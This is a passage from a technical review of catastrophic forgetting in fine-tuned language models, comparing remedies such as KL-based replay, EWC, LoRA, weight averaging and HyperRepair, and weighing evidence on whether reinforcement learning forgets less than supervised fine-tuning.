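The comparison may overstate FINCH's advantage, because Prashant and colleagues chose the settings of the competing methods by accuracy on the new task alone. A constant learning rate somewhat below the best one for the new task might have kept most of the gain with much less forgetting. Their proof also assumes plain gradient descent, in which a steeper slope produces a longer step. They trained with the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the slope, so a high loss doesn't necessarily produce a long step. FINCH may work only because it starts slowly. It is still easy to try, since it needs no old data and the training program already calculates the loss.

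### Mixing old material back in

Replay adds the term for old material that the SFT loss lacks:

L(total) = L(new) + λ L(replay)

The replay loss measures how well the model handles old material, and λ sets the weight of that loss. The old material is hard to obtain because few developers publish their pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, sampled text from the model instead. Pretraining teaches a language model to reproduce the distribution of its training text, so text generated by a frozen copy of the base model can stand in for the original.

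They first tested replay on a tiny model with two million weights, which learned four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed whenever it learned a new one. They then froze a copy of the model before each new task and used the copy to generate examples of the earlier tasks for replay. With this change, the model learned all four tasks without forgetting any.

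The replay loss can be either the ordinary next-token loss, which raises the probability of the replayed text, or the forward KL divergence from the base model to the policy. For text that the base model wrote, the two losses differ on average only by a constant, so their average push on the weights is the same. The next-token loss is noisier. Suppose that after "The sky is", the base model gives "blue" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. If the sampled text contains "grey", the next-token loss pushes the policy towards "grey" until further samples restore the balance, whereas the KL divergence compares the policy with both probabilities at once.

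When the text comes from a source other than the original model, the next-token loss and the KL loss have different gradients even on average. The next-token loss trains the model to predict that text better than it did before fine-tuning, while the KL loss only penalises changes in its predictions.

Marek and colleagues compared the options by pretraining a model of 205 million weights on educational web pages and then fine-tuning it on mathematical text. Plain fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but worsened its predictions on web pages. Replay with the KL loss prevented forgetting best, and self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. The next-token loss was slightly less effective.

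The most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released chat model. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Sampling old training material from a chat model is difficult because the model is usually trained only on the replies, so it may not learn to write the users' questions. The team therefore prompted the model with only the token that marks the beginning of a text. It wrote passages much like pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, a history of the Cinderella story and the opening of a Python program. As an alternative source of replay text, the team used the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3.

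Plain fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and science. The KL loss prevented almost all of this drop with either source of text. Using the next-token loss on OLMo's data caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss forced the model to learn a second new distribution on top of Verilog.

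Multiple-choice tests can miss much of the damage. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that fine-tuning did most of its harm on tasks where the model has to write something, such as following instructions, programming or refusing a harmful request, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Replaying web-like text may protect a model's knowledge better than its refusals, and the Verilog experiment did not test refusals.

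*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) also found little benefit from borrowed data. It trained a Qwen2.5 model on Brazil's official clinical guidelines, with half of the training mix drawn from FineWeb, a collection of mostly English web pages, as a substitute for Qwen's pretraining data. General accuracy was only half a point higher than with plain fine-tuning, and the model learned less about the guidelines. The benefit shrank further with more training data.

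Replay adds work to each step, but it can make training faster overall. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small English-language models until each reached the same loss on Spanish text. Low learning rates caused less forgetting but needed many more steps. Once the rate was low, halving it doubled the number of steps and brought little further benefit. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target loss quickly without much forgetting. To save time in this experiment, the team put Spanish and English passages in the same batch and used the next-token loss for both.

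### When the model has no room left

Replay stops working when a model cannot store both the old material and the new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store two to four bits of information per weight, so a model with six million weights would store at most 24 million bits, or three megabytes.

The team pretrained models of this size for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on Spanish, using KL replay to preserve their English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens of text per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. Another, pretrained on about 17,000 tokens per weight, or 100 billion in total, got worse in English with every improvement in Spanish. A strong replay term preserved the English of such heavily trained models but prevented them from reaching the target in Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data.

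Limited capacity is thus a second possible cause of catastrophic overtraining, alongside the sharpness that Rofin and colleagues measured. A lower learning rate can compensate for sharpness, but a model that has reached its capacity needs more weights or will lose some of what it has learned. When Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, though replay made a bigger difference than size.

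Some developers now train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so the limit could matter in practice. But most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 50 million weights, and none of the experiments measured stored information directly. The billion-weight Llama model evidently had enough capacity for Verilog.

### Anchoring the important weights

An engineer can also penalise changes to the weights. The simplest penalty, often called L2 regularisation, is the same for any weight moved a given distance from its old value. But a penalty strong enough to protect the important weights also stops the unimportant ones from adapting to the new task.

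Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, sets a separate price for each weight. After a network has learned task A, it trains on task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ measures how much task A depends on it, and the sum runs over all the weights. Each weight behaves as if a spring held it to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. F comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum equals the curvature of the loss, so with λ at 1 the penalty is an estimate of how much the old loss will rise.

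The estimate treats every weight separately. If the old task depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not affect the old task, yet EWC penalizes both changes. The full table of curvatures would avoid this error, but for a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on recognising handwritten digits, with a different fixed scrambling of the pixels for each task. Plain training destroyed performance on earlier tasks. L2 regularisation preserved more of it but kept the network from learning new tasks properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train agents on sets of ten Atari games, with up to one point per game for human-level play. Agents trained with EWC learned to play several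 games, while agents trained without it forgot each game as they learned the next, so their total scores stayed below one.

The uniform penalty has had modest effects on language models. In Lin and colleagues' MedCalc experiments at the higher learning rate, it raised general ability by only 1.5 points. In the test with invented authors, it reduced Qwen3-4B's average drop from 9.6 points to 5.4 without lowering accuracy on the new facts. Full EWC is harder to apply because it needs examples of the old tasks to calculate F and stores two extra numbers for every weight, or 14 billion for a model with seven billion weights.

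### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix:

W(new) = W(old) + γAB

A and B are thin matrices and γ is a scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. Engineers use LoRA mainly to save memory, but many also expected it to reduce forgetting, because at rank 16 each weight matrix can change in at most 16 independent directions.

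Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found support for this expectation in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, and measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests, against 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. But full fine-tuning solved up to 49.7% of the new programming problems, while LoRA solved 41.7% at rank 64 and 35.8% at rank 16.

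Raising the rank to 256 let LoRA match full fine-tuning on programming while still forgetting less. In mathematics, LoRA at that rank forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues judged full fine-tuning the better tradeoff. Among 50 attempts at each programming problem, the LoRA model also produced more distinct solutions than the fully fine-tuned model, though fewer than the base model.

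Marek and colleagues found the opposite with their 205-million-weight model, where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. But they trained every method at the same learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A rate that was too low could explain why LoRA learned less, but it does not readily explain why LoRA forgot more.

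*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) resolves much of the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at the learning rates that gave the best results on the new task. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they did this: LoRA learned less and forgot less. But they also compared the methods at many learning rates and many points during training. In their experiments with the small model GPT-2, for every copy trained with LoRA there was a fully fine-tuned copy that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Lowering the learning rate can make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too.

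Full fine-tuning had the same advantage on Llama-2-7B, but the team tested that model only on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already preferred full fine-tuning. The advantage also depended on fine-tuning with the same optimiser as in pretraining. GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW forgot less when fine-tuned with AdamW, and the same was true of Muon, a newer optimiser. Liu and colleagues argue that each optimiser leaves a model sensitive to different kinds of change, and that its own updates tend to avoid the most harmful ones.

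LoRA does not guarantee protection against forgetting. In the Brazilian study, it learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, with drops of 11.1 and 14.1 points on an instruction-following test. The researchers suspect that LoRA adds strong new directions, unrelated to the base model's, to the weight matrices, and that these disturb other tasks.

Even when LoRA prevents forgetting, the final model may be worse than one trained with full fine-tuning. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older and much smaller language model, learned several tasks in a row. LoRA reduced average forgetting from 19.9 points to 0.6. But average accuracy over all the tasks at the end was 59.5% with LoRA and 64.5% with full fine-tuning, because the LoRA model had learned less in the first place.

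*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train only a few weights, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of 12 settings. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) introduces LaLoRA, which adds a penalty to LoRA to protect sensitive weights, much as EWC does. When used to teach Llama 3.2 school mathematics, LaLoRA balanced learning and forgetting better than earlier variants of LoRA.

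### Repairing a model after training

The simplest repair takes a weighted average of the base model and the fine-tuned one:

θ(average) = (1 − α) θ(base) + α θ(fine-tuned)

The curvature account suggests that interpolating between the base and fine-tuned weights should undo more of the forgetting than of the improvement on the new task. Suppose the loss on each task is quadratic, with the base model at the minimum for the old task and the fine-tuned model at the minimum for the new one. Halfway between them, the old task's loss has risen only a quarter as much as it does at the fine-tuned model, while three quarters of the improvement in the new task's loss remains.

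Results with real models have been less neat. In the MedCalc experiments at the higher learning rate, averaging raised general ability from 38.1% to 64.4% but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8% to 40.1%. Fine-tuning at the lower rate without averaging gave better scores on both. In the experiments with invented authors, Qwen3-4B lost 15.7 points on the general tests with averaging, compared with 9.6 with ordinary SFT. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the new facts, which may have favoured a run that had moved far from the base model. Averaging can also fail because the bowl is only an approximation, and the loss may rise along the line between two distant models. Still, averaging requires no training, and an engineer can test several values of α in an afternoon.

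HyperRepair, from Tang and colleagues, leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and adds a small side network. The side network reads the model's internal representations and calculates a correction to the last one, just before the model chooses a token:

h(repaired) = h + g(x) h(side)

Here g(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 for general questions, where the correction should apply, and towards 0 for prompts from the new task, where the fine-tuned model should answer without it.

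Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained a generator network to produce them. Its input is a "fingerprint" of the damaged model, which records how the model's internal representations on 150 general prompts differ from the base model's. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 12 different tasks. In the main experiment, they trained the generator on nine of these tasks and then used it to repair the models fine-tuned on the other three.

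The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general tests and kept 99.5% of their own pre-repair average on the new tasks. Before the repair, they averaged about 82% of the base models' general score, so HyperRepair recovered roughly three fifths of the loss. Some of that recovery must be new learning, since a repaired Qwen model scored 70.4% on one test where the base model scored 51.4%. In the average, such gains offset failures on other tests. After training to classify legal clauses, Llama solved no problems in two programming tests. The repair raised its scores to 14.6% and 17.6%, still far below the base model's 36.6% and 47.6%.

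The repair also keeps much of its benefit without the fingerprints. When every damaged Qwen model got the same side network, the average general score was only 2.2 points lower than with the full repair, which had raised it by about seven points. Without the gate, the correction was always on, and general scores rose but performance on the new tasks fell.

### An order for trying them

Every remedy requires testing the old abilities, because no measurement from training on the new task reliably reveals forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked the new-task loss and how far the weights moved, and neither distinguished runs with catastrophic forgetting from runs without it. A few tests may be enough. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as a suite of nine.

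A sensible first attempt is ordinary fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining, a small batch and a learning rate chosen by both the gain on the new task and the drop on old ones. Joshi and colleagues search for this rate by starting in the middle of the range, lowering the rate if the average drop on old tasks exceeds two points, and raising it otherwise. Their search took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for two of their three tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best result on the third.

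If the model learns too little at a safe learning rate, FINCH is the next method to try because it takes the least computation. Replay with the KL loss on the model's own text comes after that, since it has stronger evidence but takes more computation. Training on on-policy data is another option. LoRA makes sense when memory is limited, provided the engineer searches for its learning rate separately. EWC is one of the last methods to try because it needs a lot of resources and little of the evidence for it comes from large language models.

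| Remedy | Old data needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | None | More steps and a few trial runs |
| FINCH | None | A search for the base rate |
| Replay with the KL loss | None, if the base model can write it | Sampling the text, and running the frozen model during training |
| LoRA | None | A search for the rank and learning rate, but less memory |
| EWC | Examples of the old tasks | Two stored numbers per weight |
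| Weight averaging | None | A round of tests for each mixture |
| HyperRepair | Labelled examples of general tasks | Several fine-tuned models to learn from, and a side network that runs for every token |

Repairing a model suits engineers who cannot repeat the fine-tuning. For a single model, averaging is worth a quick test. HyperRepair's preparation is worthwhile only for someone who maintains many models fine-tuned from the same base.

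## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

RL trains a model on answers it has just written (on-policy data), so it might disturb earlier abilities less than SFT on answers from another source. In 2025 two groups reported that RL caused far less forgetting than SFT, and both attributed this to on-policy data. Joshi and colleagues later replied that much of the damage blamed on SFT came from the learning rates and batch sizes used.

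Comparisons of forgetting need to account for how much the model learned from the new task. A training run that hardly changes the model causes little forgetting but also teaches it little, so a small drop on old tasks counts in a method's favour only if the model also clearly improved on the new one.

### The first comparisons

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with three billion weights, to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, they collected answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and kept the correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO without a KL penalty and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and common sense.

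The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best runs, meaning those that no other run beat on both the new task and the old tests. With RL, scores on the old tests stayed almost level as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, they fell, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop. SFT on chemistry caused the same loss on the old tests in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

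Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found similar gaps in four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), the multiple-choice exam MMLU, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on harder mathematics and on two sets of prompts that check how a model handles harmful requests. The SFT examples were correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The results for the two biggest models are below, in percentage points. A negative drop means the average on the other tasks rose.

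| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

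SFT improved instruction following more than GRPO did, but on the other tasks it caused a lot of forgetting for a gain that GRPO roughly matched or exceeded. The Countdown rows are the least informative because the SFT examples for that task contained no reasoning, according to Joshi and colleagues. The SFT models therefore learned to answer at once, while the GRPO models could work the puzzle out first. This may also explain an odd result on a conversation test in which a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown, and none after SFT on it. A model that has learned to reply with only an equation would lose most of these comparisons even if it had kept its other abilities.

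### Distance from the base model as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to know what determines the amount of forgetting. Because this takes hundreds of training runs to answer, they built a toy problem for a small network, called ParityMNIST. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, in which it recognises items of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

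RL rewarded every answer of the right parity, whereas SFT needed particular labels to train on. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Both versions damaged the network's recognition of clothing more than RL did at the same accuracy on digits.

The runs fell on a single curve, with an R² of 0.96, when the researchers plotted forgetting against the forward KL divergence from the base model to the trained one, measured on the digit task. Reverse KL fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, but the R² for the size of the weight change was only 0.34 to 0.58, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

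Two perfect solutions can lie at different distances from the base model. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and the base model gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. The smallest change that makes the model always right is to drop the odd digits and raise each even one to 20%. The reverse KL from this policy to the base model is log(0.20/0.18), or 0.11 nats. A policy that always answers 0 is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is log(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats.

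RL tends towards a solution closer to the original model because it reinforces each right answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, whereas SFT pulls the model towards whichever right answers the training examples contain. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the policy closest to the original model among those that always answer correctly.

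If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, SFT on the nearest correct answers should cause no more forgetting than RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each picture, the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model's and drawing the SFT labels from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot even less than RL. SFT on answers from a model trained with RL matched RL's tradeoff between learning the new task and forgetting. In both cases, the training answers, rather than the algorithm, determined the forgetting. Most real tasks have no direct equivalent of the oracle, since nobody can list, for example, every correct proof of a theorem along with the probability that the base model gives it.

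Later evidence linking KL to forgetting is weaker. Chen and colleagues measured forward KL in their own runs and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit. KL did separate GRPO from SFT, since GRPO stayed closest to the base model on every task for which they reported KL. KL was less reliable for ranking different kinds of SFT. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU with the larger model's answers, the KL was 48.4 and the drop was 28.9 points. With the model's own answers, the KL was lower, at 39.3, but the drop was larger, at 34.6 points. They estimated each KL from 100 examples, so noise may account for part of the mismatch.

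### Fresh samples or wrong answers

Unlike SFT, RL uses on-policy data and trains the model to avoid wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Also trains against wrong answers | Trains on right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy data | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Off-policy data | SimPO | SFT |

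1–0 Reinforce is effectively rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh answers from the current model. SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation, was trained here on right and wrong answers that both came from outside the model. 1–0 Reinforce forgot roughly as little as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. On this task, the protection therefore came from the on-policy data.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not score each answer relative to others in its group. With REINFORCE, Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.6 points on MMLU, compared with 14.6 with GRPO, but it kept its other abilities.

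They then tested how fresh the data had to be. In what they call Self-SFT, the model wrote five answers to every question before training, and SFT used the correct ones throughout. This still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, SFT reached about the same accuracy or better on the new task, with little or no forgetting. This is a useful compromise because it takes much less coordination between generating answers and training than sampling at every step.

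The failure of Self-SFT is hard to reconcile with the oracle experiment. The base model's own correct answers, in the proportions in which it gives them, form the closest distribution to the base model's that contains only correct answers. A handful of samples may be too few to represent that distribution, and SFT then repeatedly pushes the model towards those particular answers. High learning rates would make this worse, and the smaller models in these experiments were trained at 1 × 10⁻⁴.

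### One peak and two peaks

RL's good record of retaining old abilities surprised people who reasoned from the KL divergence each method minimizes. SFT minimizes forward KL, which tends to spread a policy over all the target's peaks. RL with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, which lets the policy settle on one peak and ignore the rest. This reasoning suggests that RL should lose more old abilities than SFT.

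Chen and colleagues used bell curves to show where the reasoning goes wrong. Points on a number line represent the model's possible outputs. The target distribution has a large peak at −3, which represents the old abilities and holds 75% of the probability. A small peak at 3.5 represents the new task. They measured how much of each peak the policy covered, from 0 to 1.

In the first simulation, the policy is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak and can reach the new one only by moving or widening. Forward KL widens it, so some of it stays near the old peak, while reverse KL moves more of it to the new one. By the time coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9, coverage of the old one had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. Forward KL therefore forgot slightly less, which fits the usual intuition.

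In the second simulation, the policy starts with two peaks, a large one at −3.5 and a small one at 0.5. With reverse KL, training moves the small peak to 3.5 and leaves the large one almost unchanged, because most of the policy's samples fall on the old peak, where it already matches the target. With forward KL, all the samples come from the new peak. Raising their probability lowers the probability of everything else, and coverage of the old peak falls by 0.12.

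A language model behaves differently for different kinds of prompt, so it resembles the two-peak policy more than the single curve. But RL's advantage in the simulation has limits. RL began to forget as well when the new peak was 4 to 6 units from the policy's small one instead of 3. The SFT data also contained no samples from the old peak, and adding some, as replay does, should remove much of the difference between the two methods.

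### SFT with better settings

Joshi and colleagues repeated several experiments in which SFT had done badly, changing only its learning rate and batch size. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, the model's accuracy on the new task rose from 41.2% to 67.4%, but its average on six older tests fell from 65.0% to 54.3%. With a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, it scored 9.27 points higher on the older tests than in the first run but 1.03 points lower on tool use, so choosing between the runs by new-task accuracy alone would have favored the first.

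They also revisited four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, earlier settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.34, 33.00 | 12.13, −0.55 | 11.95, 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.56, 25.92 | 18.16, 1.60 | 21.39, 1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.32, 24.00 | 6.23, 2.72 | 8.65, 0.09 |
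| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.25, 20.77 | 24.61, 3.88 | 21.60, 0.26 |

The first row was the worst case for SFT in the earlier study. With new settings, SFT matched GRPO there, learning more and forgetting less than before. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for this model, but their released script used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. Joshi and colleagues reproduced the severe forgetting at that higher rate.

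GRPO kept a clear lead on MMLU with the smaller model. On instruction following, it learned more than the retuned SFT in the larger model and preserved more in the smaller one. It might have done better still if its settings had been tuned as carefully. Joshi and colleagues searched for good SFT settings, but for GRPO they copied the earlier work's settings as closely as they could establish them.

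Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate with Self-SFT. This reduced forgetting, but the model could not reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues may have succeeded because they also cut the batch size, from 128 to 16 in three of the four comparisons. The model therefore took eight times as many steps in each pass. Because they changed the learning rate and batch size together, we can't tell from these runs how much each contributed.

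The reply is a weaker objection to the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, who had already compared many settings, including SFT at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16. But that was their lowest learning rate, and Lin and colleagues found that smaller rates can reduce the damage to general abilities with little loss on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues may therefore not have tested the best settings for SFT.

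### On-policy training without a reward

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) offers a cleaner test of on-policy data, because it learns from the same example answers as SFT. Shenfeld introduced it with another team in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). It uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher sees the question together with the example answer, and at every point in the student's text it computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

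L(SDFT) = E[ Σ KL( π_teacher(· | x, y*, ŷ so far) ‖ π(· | x, ŷ so far) ) ]

Here y* is the example answer, ŷ is the answer that the student wrote, and the sum runs over the tokens of ŷ. Suppose the student has written "The product is" and gives the right compound a probability of 10%. The teacher, which is also given y*, might assign that compound 70%, so the student learns to give it a higher probability. The student never has to copy the example's wording. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. After each step, for instance, they might be set to 99% of the old teacher's weights plus 1% of the new student's.

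Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with SDFT and with SFT on chemistry, tool use and questions from the American bar exam, and measured forgetting with nine tests of older abilities. They chose the settings for both methods by two rules. Under the first, they picked the run with the largest difference between its gain on the new task and its drop on the older abilities. Under the second, they picked the run with the largest gain among those whose drop stayed within a limit, such as two or three points. The first rule gave these results.

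| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were close on the first two tasks, but SDFT did better on the bar exam. When forgetting was limited to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the exam and SFT gained 7.3. With a limit of two points, SDFT gained 8.6 and SFT again gained 7.3. SDFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates, but it took about 1.9 times as much computation to train.

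SDFT still needed a check on old abilities. Choosing its bar-exam settings by the gain alone raised the gain by 0.1 points but increased the drop in old abilities by 3.1. Even a rule that also counts the drop can miss serious damage, because it averages nine tests. In the bar-exam runs this rule selected, instruction following fell by about 23 points with either method.

### Looking for a mechanism

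Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked inside the network for the difference between RL and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with each method and studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. To find the heads responsible for an answer, they replaced heads' outputs with those from an altered question and searched for a small set of replacements that changed the answer. This set, called a circuit, contained 297 heads in the base model, about half of the total. After two passes through the data, the RL model's circuit still contained 72.5% of those heads and the SFT model's contained 59.0%.

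The RL model forgot less, even though it had the larger KL divergence from the base model. This may not contradict the KL account, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues had measured it on the new one. The circuit is also a doubtful measure of forgetting, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues identified it with chemistry questions, which belong to the new task. They also describe the RL run as starting from the SFT model, so it was not an independent alternative to SFT. They tested only one model, so the result is at most suggestive.

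*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more precise theoretical explanation for a simpler kind of model. It separates what an answer means from how the model phrases it. The model answers questions whose answers can mean one of two things, such as yes or no, and has several tokens for each meaning. It scores every token and outputs the one with the highest score.

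Suppose the correct answer to an old question is yes. The model scores "yes" and "yep" at 2.0 each and "no" and "nope" at 1.5 each, so it answers correctly. SFT on a new task then uses correct examples from a teacher who always writes "nope" for a negative answer but uses "yes" and "yep" equally often. Training raises the score of "nope" by 0.8 and lowers that of "no" by 0.8, and the change carries over to the old question because it resembles the new ones. "Nope" now has the highest score, 2.3, so the model answers the old question incorrectly, even though the average score of the negative answers is still 1.5.

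The update rules show why RL avoids this. If w is the list of weights for token a, and x represents the question, then one step changes the weights by

SFT: η ( 1[a = a*] − π(a | x) ) x

RL: η π(a | x) ( R(a) − R̄ ) x

where η is the learning rate, a* is the teacher's token, 1[a = a*] equals one for that token and zero for the others, R is the reward, and R̄ is its average under the current policy. SFT raises the teacher's token and lowers its synonyms. RL gives "yes" and "yep" the same reward, so if they start with equal probabilities, they receive equal pushes and stay equal.

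Liang and colleagues prove that a model which starts with perfect accuracy and no preference among synonyms keeps its accuracy under RL. Under SFT, it temporarily makes errors if the teacher's preference among synonyms is stronger for one meaning than for the other and the new questions have something in common on average. Those errors disappear with small steps and enough further training. In simulations of eight consecutive tasks with 25 questions each, RL caused some forgetting, but less than SFT at every learning rate. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate favours RL, because RL then takes a shorter step towards the right meaning, according to the paper's equations.

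Unfamiliar phrasing in the training data cannot explain all forgetting in large models. Self-SFT trains a model on its own phrasing, yet it still caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

RL was causing forgetting in chat models before these comparisons began. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses when developers train it to follow people's wishes. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from 2022, including OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. OpenAI's remedy was a form of replay that added the pretraining loss on ordinary text to the RL updates. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, call this method effective but point out that supplying the old data during training is complicated.

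On-policy data can even cause forgetting, because a model practises only in the situations it currently reaches. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this in game-playing agents, which are much smaller than language models. One agent had learned to play NetHack, a game of exploration in a randomly generated dungeon, by imitating a strong hand-written program. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. As RL trained it on that level, it lost its skills for deeper levels before it could use them, and its score fell.

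The researchers then added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original agent's choices, averaged over the situations the new agent encountered, and the score rose above 10,000. The same penalty failed when the original agent knew only the later stages of a task, because it kept the new agent close to the original's useless behaviour in the early stages. Rehearsing the original agent's choices in stored situations from the later stages worked better in that case. A simulated robot trained this way completed a sequence of four jobs in 80% of its attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch, even though the robot had started with the skills for the last two jobs.

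A language model trained with RL on mathematics is in a similar position, because it isn't trained on poetry or refusals. In the text experiments described above, it mostly kept such abilities, but Kumar and colleagues found much worse damage in models that also read images. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on one subject at a time (navigation, medical textbook questions or puzzles) and tested them on ten other benchmarks. After GRPO on the medical questions, the smallest model answered 99.8% of them correctly, but its score for counting objects in pictures had lost 67.4% of its original value. Its reasoning was still fluent but no longer matched the picture, and it sometimes counted objects that were not there.

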